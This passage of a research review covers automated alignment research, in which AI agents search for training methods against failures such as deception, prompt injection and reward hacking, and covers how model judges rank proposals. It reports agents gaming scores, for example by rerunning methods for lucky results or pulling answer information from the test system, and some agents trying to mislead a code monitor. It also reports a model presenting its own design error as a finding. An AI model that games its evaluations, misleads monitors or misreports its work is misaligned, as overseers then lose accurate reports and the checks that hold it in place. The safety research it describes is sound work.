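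To see whether the methods worked elsewhere, the researchers applied two of them to judging maths answers and computer code, adjusting the settings but not the methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline for code. The other scored 0.75 on maths but worsened results on code. It relied heavily on the student's first guesses, which are much poorer for code.

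Wen and colleagues also tried the label-correcting method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The model's first guesses were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. If the student in the example gave A a 50% chance, Bayes' rule would return 60%, the same probability the teacher's label implied. Wen and colleagues had tried only one simple way of getting those guesses from the model, and suspect a better one might have helped.

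The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* put this failure in its headline, which reports that the results "vanished in production". That is fair, but the trial tested only one method. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, while Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that scored 0.78. So nobody has reported whether the method that scored 0.97 would have done better.

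### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach from one problem to ten. For each problem, a team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of published methods, written by four other agents, and then tried to improve an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each new method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. Teams worked for up to 48 hours and usually proposed 150 to 220 methods.

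Chen and colleagues measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much the method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, a measure similar to PGR. If a method raises a model's score from 0.5 to 0.8, it has closed 0.3 of a possible 0.5, or 60%.

They then combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root, so an agent can't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing very well on the others. Suppose a method closes 0.6, 0.5 and 0 of the gap on three benchmarks. The ordinary average is 0.37, but the geometric mean is 0. If the method closes 0.1 of the gap on the third benchmark, the geometric mean rises to 0.31.

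The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The last column of the table describes a **held-out test**, meaning one not used in the agents' search.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | What the held-out test used instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | 26% | Another dataset, where the user keeps pushing back |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | Science questions |
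| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% | Other games from the same benchmark |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% | Cases under a different privacy law |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | Scenes with two people, and other occupations |
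| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | An unfamiliar family of jailbreaks |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | A different incentive to deceive |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | Choices in text adventures |

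The percentages come from different models and benchmarks, so they do not show that reward hacking is generally easier to fix than sycophancy. The held-out tests also vary in difficulty, since switching to another game from the same benchmark is a much smaller change than moving from plain text to tool use.

On all ten held-out tests, the method that scored highest in the search beat the untrained model. For each failure, Chen and colleagues then picked the leading method that did best on the held-out test and tried it on a model with 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters, and the improvements carried over.

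They also ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents awkward situations for another and a judge rates the worst behaviour it finds. The trained models behaved more safely than the untrained ones for almost every type of failure and conversation length. The audits are the cleanest evidence in these experiments because nobody had used their results to choose a method.

The number of benchmarks mattered a great deal. In a longer version of the report, Chen and colleagues describe a team that worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. When they repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three larger teams, each with its own single benchmark, the winning methods made almost no difference on average on tests the agents had not been optimising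 for.

A jailbreak benchmark used alone also rewards a model for refusing everything. Chen and colleagues checked for this separately. On one benchmark, the methods that failed the check closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. One rejected method produced a model that answered only 6% of harmless requests, and without the check it could easily have looked like a success.

Even a good set of benchmarks may stop being informative near the top of the ranking. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking, on a scale where lower is safer:

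| | Untrained model | Middle-ranked method | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. This is limited evidence, with two failures and four audited methods for each, but it suggests that the last hours of a search may be better spent on running more tests than on raising the score.

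### The cost to other abilities

Safety training can make a model worse at other tasks, so Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. Each test had a few hundred questions, so this check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods passed because each drop was within the margin of error, but a drop in all ten is hard to explain by chance.

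This is probably the best argument for the changes Chen and colleagues made to the report's wording. Anthropic released it on 28 August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the abstract described the methods as preserving general capability. The current version drops "reliably" from the title, limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, and describes the methods in its abstract as "largely preserving" capability. The main text does not explain the new title, but the narrower claim fits the evidence better. Failures that are rare, or that appear only in newer models, may have no benchmark for the agents to optimise.

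### The agents' methods and the researchers' ideas

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. The researchers averaged two and a half years in AI safety, and each had published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues then carried out the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

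The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. However, the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results and could not revise them. The score is a geometric mean, so a zero on one benchmark makes the whole score zero. An agent that got a zero could find the weak benchmark and improve its method on the next attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

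The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and Chen and colleagues note that picking the highest of many noisy scores overestimates how well that method performs. They read the contest as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. People would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would find promising methods, and people would then refine them.

Anthropic's summary of the study gives a more striking result for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. The 85% averages the agents' best methods over several runs, while the 20% averages six human proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

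The two best ideas for reducing deception were similar. Small models often state a fact correctly when asked plainly, then contradict it when the user offers a tip or builds a falsehood into the question. Both the researcher and the agent proposed collecting the model's answers to plain questions and training it to give the same answers under pressure. The researcher concentrated the training on questions where pressure had changed the model's answer. The agent added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement in them was true or false, so that the model had to learn to correct falsehoods rather than contradict whatever it was told.

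An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so running five for the full 48 hours would cost $960, plus the graphics processors. Paying one researcher for eight hours costs $1,200. A laboratory that already has benchmarks it trusts can therefore search through 150 or more methods for the price of one human idea.

### A second trial on a production model

All ten searches used small models. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Because fixing one failure can worsen another, the agent had to address all ten failures together. It could write training data but could not change the training method.

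In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 datasets. The best, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure.

The result is much more promising than April's failed trial on Sonnet 4, but it's easy to overstate. The agent was directly raising its score on the Petri audits, so they were no longer an independent test. The efficiency figure compares data aimed at ten measured failures with a procedure that has to cover everything else Anthropic cares about. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

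### Whether variety and human direction help

Agents working side by side tend to end up pursuing the same idea, and the two studies differ on how much this matters. In April, Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent on the first team was assigned its own vague starting point, such as looking inside the student model or giving some training examples more weight. Agents on the second team chose their own, and soon settled on a few approaches, mainly self-training, where a model learns from its own predictions. The second team still reached almost three times the human score, but the first improved faster and finished higher.

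Vague directions also worked better than precise ones. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance during development, the agents did much worse. The ideas clustered around self-training, and many that sounded principled failed in practice. A fixed sequence of steps also hurt, because it kept agents from running a quick, small test of an assumption before building on it. Both lessons come from development runs, not full-scale comparisons, though the first fits what happened to machine-written proposals in Si and colleagues' studies.

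In August, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs, each from one researcher's idea, with instructions to carry it out faithfully and then improve on it or, after a fair trial, abandon it. These runs did about as well as 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction, and any difference was too small to detect.

Chen and colleagues then tested variety directly on jailbreaks. Some teams got five different human ideas, some shared one, and some got none. To measure variety, they sorted the methods into eight families and calculated how evenly a team used them, on a scale from 0 bits (every recent method in one family) to 3 bits (all eight used equally). Teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits and teams with one at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and later all the teams were near 0.4 bits, which is what a team would score if 92% of its methods came from one family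 and 8% from another. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but chance could explain the gap.

Part of the disagreement may come from the survey of published work. The August agents had all read it, so even those not given a human idea had human guidance. Chen and colleagues likewise say that their comparison does not test whether human ideas help. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from the sycophancy experiment, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though with only one run of each kind.

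The problems differed too. In August the agents could do well by refining the favoured approach in the literature, whereas on April's problem, looking elsewhere seems to have worked better. But Wen and colleagues compared only two teams, so luck may account for some of the difference in April. For a problem with a large literature, the August result is the better guide. Giving agents different vague starting points still takes almost no effort, and is a sensible precaution where little has been published.

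Forcing agents to be original had mixed results. For two failures, power seeking and sycophancy, Chen and colleagues allowed training with a method only if another model rated the method as surprising. The winning methods became more novel than the researchers' ideas and did at least as well on the benchmarks. In the audits, the novel method for power seeking was far safer than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse than its ordinary counterpart.

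What agents are allowed to change in a model can matter more than where they start. In another experiment on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues found that agents limited to ordinary training on example answers closed 4.5% of the gap, however freely they wrote the examples. Agents that could also train the model to match the word probabilities of a modified copy of itself closed 18.7%, and agents with no restrictions closed 26.4%. A team whose search stalls may therefore need to allow more kinds of changes before it makes more attempts.

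Cutting off the agents' internet access made no difference that Chen and colleagues could detect, though this was again a single run. If the result holds up, an operator could give the agents the survey of published work and then disconnect them, which would follow the rule of choosing the system with the least access.

### Gaming the score

Score gaming means raising a score without improving what it was meant to measure. In April, some agents guessed the right labels from accidental patterns in the test data, without using the weak teacher. Others repeated a method with different random numbers and kept the luckiest result, or extracted information about the correct answers from the test system. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tests resistant to gaming, but none of them had predicted these tricks, and they found new ones after each repair.

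They disqualified the entries they caught, but a held-out test isn't always enough. On maths and code, some methods that relied on accidental patterns also did well on test data from a different source, because it contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues recommend searching with several datasets at once and then testing the results on new ones.

Chen and colleagues built more safeguards into the August study:

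- The agents never saw the test questions. They handed over a trained model, and a separate evaluator returned only total scores. The held-out data sat in a part of the computer that the agents had no permission to read.
- Before training, an agent had to write a short paper on its method, without results. The system then froze the text, so that the agent could not adjust its explanation to fit the outcome.
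- A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and blocked methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Another monitor checked that the code did what the paper described. Any later change to the code needed fresh approval.

After the runs, Chen and colleagues had a model search the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating, and it confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in case noise produced a better score. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three in its search, and none became a reported method.

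The true rate could be higher, since 2.4% counts only the cases the monitor recognised. The monitor shares its training with the agents it checks and may share their blind spots. It also depends on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning. Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, so Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases. Anthropic doesn't assume that later models will do the same.

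Wen and colleagues conclude that the hard part of this kind of research is shifting from proposing ideas to designing evaluations. The August results support this conclusion. Agents raised nearly every score that Chen and colleagues gave them to improve, but whether the methods were useful depended on how well people had chosen the benchmarks.

### Choosing the next experiment

A genetic algorithm could also search for training methods, since it needs only a score. Wen and colleagues tried this kind of search during development and came to prefer agents. A good idea may score poorly because of one badly chosen setting, and an algorithm that has only the score might discard the idea. An agent can read the training records, correct the setting and run the experiment again.

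*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models make such choices on eight open-ended problems from AI research and development. The model under test designs each experiment and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent does the programming, so a model gets no advantage from writing better code. Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same job and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the standard.

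The measure is how much computing a model needs to match that attempt. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it would need about 17 hours of computing where an expert needed 40. This estimate is rough because it comes from only eight problems, and the true figure could plausibly be from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

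Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores still double about every 14.6 months. The models are rapidly getting faster at reaching an expert's result, but their ability to improve on it is growing much more slowly.

*TasteVal* gives the model a problem, so it does not test whether models can tell which problems are worth solving. Baig and colleagues found that models are still worse than researchers at judging written safety proposals. The tasks in *TasteVal* also come from general AI development rather than safety work, although choosing a training experiment probably takes much the same skill in both.

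Anthropic suggested in April that agents might make up for poor judgement by running many experiments. That is plausible when each experiment takes 30 minutes, as in August. But Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder failures to appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and a team that waits days for each result can't try 150 methods. For those failures, an agent that chooses its experiments well would be much more useful than one that runs many.

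## Ranking a large pool of candidates

A team with 10,000 candidate proposals may have time to read only thirty closely, so a program or a language model has to discard nearly all the others. The team can catch a bad proposal when reading the shortlist, but it will have trouble noticing that a good one was ranked 4,000th, because nobody reads that far down.

### Five ways to shorten the list

A hard constraint is a condition that every candidate must meet, whatever its other merits, such as staying under a cost limit or not requiring a new treaty. A program can check these conditions instantly if candidates are lists of provisions, but a model has to read candidates written in prose, and it may miss a cost that the proposal never mentions. Hard constraints work well for conditions on which nobody would compromise but poorly for preferences, because they reject a proposal that is $100 over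 budget as well as one that costs ten times too much.

Removing duplicates saves reading time and makes the ranking fairer. Twenty versions of one idea get twenty chances at a lucky score, and the luckiest can outrank a better idea that appears only once.

A rubric lists the criteria for each mark. The judge scores every candidate separately, so 1,000 candidates need only 1,000 judgements. Rubrics work best for things a reader can find in the text, such as whether a proposal names a result that would refute it. They work less well for telling strong candidates apart, because a judge may give nearly all of them a 7 or an 8.

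Pairwise comparison asks which of two candidates is better. Comparing every pair among 1,000 candidates would take 499,500 judgements, but a tournament in which each candidate meets five opponents with similar records takes only 2,500. A standard way to turn the results into a ranking, the Bradley–Terry model, gives every candidate a positive strength and assumes that

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

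where a and b are the strengths of A and B. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A should win three quarters of the time. A program then finds the strengths that best fit the results. This method suits the last few dozen candidates, when all are respectable and the differences are hard to express in marks. It can't show whether the winner is any good, since the best of 100 worthless proposals also wins its matches.

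A forecast predicts something that people can observe later, such as whether a training method will lower the success rate of jailbreaks by ten points. A team can compare forecasts with results to learn how far to trust the forecaster. The risk is that the team will forecast whatever is easiest to count. For example, *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that estimates the feasibility of each step in a plan from the citations of related papers. But a much-cited method may still be wrong for that step or incompatible with the next one.

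It makes sense to start with the methods that are most reliable and take the least effort. In an invented example, constraints might cut 10,000 drafts to 4,000, and removing duplicates might cut those to 600. A rubric could then select 100 for a tournament, which would narrow them to 30 for people to read. The first two steps need little judgement, but the rubric and the tournament depend on how well the judge can tell good ideas from bad ones.

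### Whether models can spot a flawed proposal

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested in *SoundnessBench* whether language models can recognise an experiment that would not answer the question it was designed to answer. They started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and kept 1,099 whose reviewers largely agreed on how sound the work was. A model rewrote each paper as a proposal, with the hypothesis and the planned experiments but no results. By the reviewers' scores, 641 of the proposals were sound and 458 were not.

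Twelve models then judged the proposals. On average they approved 91.8% of the sound ones and 74.0% of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. Approval fell to 19.9% for unsound proposals, but also to 36.2% for sound ones. GPT-5.4, the best judge with the ordinary prompt, rejected every proposal it judged with the stricter one.

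Suppose that a pool of 1,000 proposals contains 100 sound ones. At the rates that Ho and colleagues measured, the models would leave the following:

| Judge and prompt | Sound proposals kept | Unsound proposals kept | Share of kept proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Average model, ordinary prompt | 92 | 666 | 12% |
| Average model, strict prompt | 36 | 179 | 17% |
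| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 75 | 319 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 66 | 250 | 21% |

The average model with an ordinary prompt barely raises the share of sound proposals in the pool. Opus 4.6 with the strict prompt doubles that share, but four in five of the proposals it keeps are still unsound. For most models, the strict prompt is the better choice when accepting bad candidates matters more than losing good ones, as it does when new candidates are easy to generate.

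The conference reviewers had read full papers, so their scores may partly reflect results that the models couldn't see. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound, almost the same rate as for those the reviewers had labeled unsound. However, only one researcher judged each proposal, so the experiment doesn't show how much better people would have done.

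The models do catch gross errors. When Ho and colleagues changed 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Access to the literature helped much less, as an evaluator that looked up related papers still approved 65.7% of unsound proposals at its most balanced setting. Larger size didn't help in the one model family they compared, where the 35-billion-parameter version rejected fewer unsound proposals than the 2-billion-parameter version.

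All twelve models are older than the best models of late 2026, which may do better. But the benchmark leaves out proposals with middling scores, the ones a real judge would find hardest. For now, it is reasonable to use a model to filter out plainly broken proposals, but models are poor at filtering out those with a subtle flaw.

### Whether models can judge novelty

Many systems that generate ideas also use a model to pick out the original ones. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (October 2026), Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues examined how much those choices depend on the wording of the request. They collected highly rated ICLR submissions whose reviewers had praised their originality, and removed the results from the abstracts. They paired each submission with an idea from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given only the research area and asked to propose something novel in one attempt. Six models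 then chose the more novel idea in each pair, with the human idea counted as the correct answer. Each model judged every pair six times, three in each order, because models often favour an option for its position.

One prompt said that reviewers at a leading conference had found one idea in each pair novel and the other not. Another only asked which idea was novel. Without the sentence about reviewers, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 52.6 points and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. Removing the sentence affected other models much less, and some prompt changes that helped one model harmed another.

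Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that the human idea was always the more novel of the two. To check this, they asked a computer science professor to judge 30 pairs without knowing which idea came from where. The professor chose the human idea in all 30 and considered none of the generated ideas novel. The result is more impressive because the best model had got 25 of these pairs wrong. But the comparison set some of the conference's best work against the first answer of a 2025 model, so it doesn't show that people always have more original ideas than machines. It is also one person's opinion. The finding about wording doesn't depend on the professor or the assumption, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

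The usual remedies did little. Showing the judge related papers raised accuracy by at most 16 points, and only for some models. In one case, a model correctly judged a combination of two concepts to be novel, then reversed that judgment after it was shown a separate paper on each concept. Reducing the models' reasoning effort lowered accuracy by at most 7 points and sometimes raised it. Two systems built to judge novelty did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt, which cost as little as 1/32 as much.

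Some models judged ideas fairly well one at a time. Under the standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.9 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to novel and unoriginal ideas, while GPT-5.2 scored 64.5. A team can't know in advance which kind of judge it has. Testing the judge on human papers is not enough, because Sternlicht and colleagues found that the model that looked steadier on human ideas could be less steady on generated ones. An easy precaution is to ask about each pair in both orders and with two wordings, and to treat any change of verdict as "don't know".

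### Whether high scores predict later impact

A judge's scores could be unstable and still be useful if they tended to pick out ideas that later proved important. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) tested this by having Llama 3.3 generate 200 ideas and comparing them with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025. The model first read papers from before June 2023 for half of the ideas, and was given only a topic for the other half. The ten topics included AI alignment and safety.

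A program looked for later papers that closely resembled each idea. It gave every paper an impact score

h = 0.6 × c + 0.4 × v

where c is the paper's citation count, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and v is 1 if a leading conference published it and 0 otherwise. Each idea received the score of its best match, or zero if it had none. A different model, Qwen3-32B, also rated all 200 ideas from 1 to 10.

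| | Ideas written after reading papers | Ideas written from a topic alone |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating by the model judge | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| Novelty rating by the model judge | 6.68 | 7.11 |
| Ideas with a matching later paper | 81% | 42% |
| Average impact score | 0.297 | 0.119 |

The judge rated two groups almost equally even though their impact scores differed by a factor of 2.5. Among the ideas written after reading, impact tended to fall as the judge's novelty ratings rose (a correlation of −0.29) and to rise slightly with its feasibility ratings (0.25). One idea, a game-theoretic framework for alignment among several agents, got 8 out of 10 but matched nothing. Jiang considered it too broad to publish.

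The negative correlation is weaker evidence against the judge than it looks. An idea scores above zero only if somebody published something very similar within 30 months, so a very original idea is likely to score zero. Scoring each idea by its best match also favours popular subjects, where an idea can match many papers and one of them may happen to be famous. Jiang acknowledges the bias towards conformity. Both models were also small and are now old. The near-identical overall ratings are more worrying, because a judge that rates vague and specific ideas almost the same isn't much use for ranking.

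High novelty ratings don't predict experimental success either. In machine-learning competitions that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues describe, the correlation between how innovative a method seemed and how well it worked was −0.06, which is close to zero. The novelty ratings may still be accurate, since a method can be original and ineffective, but a team looking for methods that work should not use novelty to rank them.

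### Whether models favour their own work

If one model writes proposals and ranks them against human ones, a bias towards its own work would push the human proposals down the list. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that this bias was no weaker in more capable models and was sometimes stronger.

A model may also fail to notice its own mistakes. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met that standard in the November round. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from the October round in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on text length too low for the models it was testing, so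 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra didn't notice its mistake and presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A model that misses a flaw when it designs an experiment may well miss it again when it grades the report.

Jiang used a judge from another developer, which is a sensible precaution against self-preference, but two models trained on similar text may still rank the same kinds of proposals highly. A team can measure the problem by adding twenty human proposals of known quality to the pool, in the same format as the others, and checking where the judge ranks them.

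### Comparing policies without a single total

A ranking of policies by total score depends on how its users weight their aims, as it did in Barnett and colleagues' search. A licensing scheme that greatly improves safety but slows research may tie with a voluntary code that has little effect on either.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Harvard's Kennedy School, offers an alternative. Carvão and colleagues interviewed experts and analysed policy texts by computer to choose several attributes of AI policies and write a rubric for each. The instrument measures how much a proposal emphasises each attribute and displays the results side by side. Users can see where two proposals differ, and can inspect the attributes, rubrics and weights to decide whether they share the priorities built into them. Carvão and colleagues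 also compared general language models with a model they calibrated on the rubrics.

The instrument suits a team that has to choose thirty policies representing different priorities. The team could keep the strongest few on each attribute, along with some balanced ones, instead of the thirty with the highest totals. That way, a proposal that is excellent in one respect but unpopular in others could still be chosen.

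But Carvão and colleagues state that the instrument rates relevance and alignment, not effectiveness or desirability. A bill that discusses accountability at length could score well on that attribute even if its inspectors had no power to enter a data centre. A language model given the rubric could also raise a proposal's score by adding a paragraph on each attribute, so it is safer to use the rubric to guide reading than to optimize generated proposals against it.

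### Why the best score is too high

Even an unbiased judge will overrate the candidate it ranks first, because part of that candidate's score is usually luck. A simple model shows how large this selection bias can be.

Suppose the candidates' true quality Q follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, so a candidate with Q = 1 is one standard deviation better than average. The judge's score is S = Q + e, where the error e is independent of Q and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ². The variance of S is therefore 1 + σ².

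For normal distributions, the expected value of Q rises in a straight line with S, and the slope of the line is the covariance of Q and S divided by the variance of S. The covariance is 1, because the error has nothing to do with quality. So a candidate with score s has

expected quality = s / (1 + σ²)

If σ = 1, errors vary as much as quality does, and a candidate's expected quality is half its score. Let m be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. Scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²), so the top-scoring candidate has an expected score of m × √(1 + σ²). Dividing by 1 + σ² gives its expected quality, m / √(1 + σ²).

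| Candidates | Size of errors (σ) | Expected score of the winner | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

With 100 candidates and σ = 1, the winner's true quality is only half as far above average as its score. If a second judge with independent errors scored the same candidate, the score would fall from 3.5 to 1.8 on average, even if that judge were no stricter than the first. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that the proposal failed a tougher test. The same applies to the winning methods of Anthropic's agents, each the best of about 150.

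In this model, duplicates can also make an average idea outrank a better one. If σ = 1 and an average idea appears in 20 versions with separate errors, the highest-scoring version has an expected score of about 1.9, compared with 1 for a single copy of an idea one standard deviation better.

With 100 candidates, halving σ raises the winner's quality to 2.2, nearly as much as generating ten times as many candidates would. A team can halve σ by averaging four independent judgements of each candidate, because the variance of an average of k independent errors is σ²/k. This takes 400 judgements. If the team instead used them to judge 400 candidates once each, the winner's quality would be about 2.1, and the team would have to generate 300 more candidates.

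To use even fewer judgements, the team can score all 100 candidates once, get three more judgements for each of the top ten, and choose the one with the best average over all four. This takes only 130 judgements, and the winner is still worth about 2.2.

### When the assumptions fail

These figures hold only if the judgements are independent, but repeated judgements from one model share its fixed preferences. Suppose that half of the error variance comes from those preferences and σ = 1. With 100 candidates, four judgements from the same model raise the winner's quality from 1.8 to just under 2.0, and a thousand would raise it only to about 2.05. Adding judges that make different mistakes therefore helps much more than asking the same judge again.

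The normal distribution also makes extreme values rare, which may be wrong for ideas. A large search is worth more than the table shows if a few proposals are far better than the rest, and less if the judge occasionally makes an enormous mistake. For example, if a model misreads one proposal in 100 and gives it full marks, a pool of 1,000 will contain about ten such proposals, and they may fill the top ten places.

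Errors are no longer independent of quality when the generator learns from the judge. If a team trains a generator on the judge's scores, or has it revise proposals until the scores improve, the generator will use anything that raises the score. It may learn to design better experiments, or it may learn to use phrases that the judge scores highly, such as "unified framework". Jiang similarly warns that optimising for a model's ratings could produce impressive but empty ideas.

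In the simple model, this kind of score gaming makes σ larger, because the judge's weaknesses inflate some candidates' scores more than others. If σ grows to 3, the top-scoring of 1,000 candidates scores about 10 but has a true value of only 1.0. With σ = 1, the top-scoring of ten candidates has a true value of 1.1. Searching a hundred times as many candidates can therefore produce a slightly worse proposal with a much higher score.

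It gets worse if improving the wording comes at the expense of the substance, because errors and quality then have a negative covariance, c. The expected quality of a candidate with score s becomes

s × (1 + c) / (1 + 2c + σ²)

With σ = 2 and c = −1, this is zero for every score, so the ranking contains no information. If c is below −1, candidates with higher scores are worse on average. The generator may also raise all its scores by the same amount, which leaves the order unchanged but makes every proposal look better than it is.

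### Checking the ranking

A team can detect some of this by rescoring finalists with a fresh evaluator that has given the generator no feedback. A person or a small experiment is better than another model because either is less likely to make errors like the first judge's. If the first judge's scores keep rising from round to round while the fresh evaluator's stay level, the generator is probably learning the judge's errors. The team has to keep the fresh scores out of the search, as with any held-out test.

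It is also worth reading some of the low-ranked candidates, chosen at random because the best of them only show what happened near the cut-off. If one in ten of 9,900 rejected proposals were good, a random sample of 60 would almost certainly include at least one. If the team finds none, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% are good, but 5% of 9,900 is still 495 proposals. The audit can therefore expose a bad filter, but it can't show that a filter rejects no good proposals. By sampling each stage's rejects separately, the team can also learn whether to repair the constraints, the rubric or the tournament.

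Evaluation is therefore a large part of the budget. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026), a survey of AI in research up to June 2026, reports that one system writes complete research papers for about $15 each. The professor who judged 30 pairs of ideas for Sternlicht and colleagues spent about five hours, or ten minutes a pair. At $150 an hour, each comparison of two abstracts would cost $25. With ten hours of a similar expert's time, a team could make 60 comparisons, perhaps 40 among the finalists and 20 between finalists and randomly chosen rejected candidates.

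## Reviewing the shortlist by hand

Before thirty proposals reach a human reviewer, a program scores them using a goal, facts and weights that somebody gave it. The reviewer can question all three.

A search only looks for proposals that fit the goal it was given. If a team asks for ways to make a chatbot refuse harmful requests, everything on the shortlist will be about refusals, even if most misuse comes from people who split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. A reviewer needs to know why the team wanted the proposals to notice that the team asked for the wrong thing.

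Reviewers also supply missing facts. A language model has no information about events after its training unless someone gives it the documents, and some useful facts aren't in any document. A reviewer may know that the regulator named in a proposal has three inspectors, or that a laboratory tried the same method last year and gave it up without announcing it.

A proposal can also look good on paper because it assumes everyone will comply. The reviewer has to ask who would fight it and who would find a way around it. For example, a rule that requires tests before a model's release gives a company a reason to delay the release and use the model internally for a year.

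Reviewing by hand also lets people reconsider the values behind the weights. People choose the weights before a search, when they can't yet see what those weights will favour. A reviewer may find that the winning package puts a heavier burden on small companies than anyone intended, and can then change the weights. Finally, a person has to be accountable for the decision. A parliament can question the official who signed a bad rule, and the official can lose their job, but a language model can't be held to account in this way.

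### Six steps

A reviewer can take each proposal through the following steps, in this order:

1. Judge the proposal before seeing the machine's score or comments. Write down "accept", "reject" or "unsure", with the main reason.
2. Restate the mechanism in your own words. Say who would do what differently and why that would reduce the harm, without using the proposal's own terms.
3. List the assumptions, including those that the proposal leaves out. For every "because" and "so" in the restatement, ask what has to be true for the next part to follow. Mark the assumption that matters most.
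4. Look for the strongest counterexample, which is a case where everyone obeys the proposal to the letter and the harm happens anyway.
5. Check the sources. Find out whether each one exists, supports the claim and is still current, and who gains if people believe it. Do the same for the source of the counterexample.
6. Record a verdict, the date, and what would change it.

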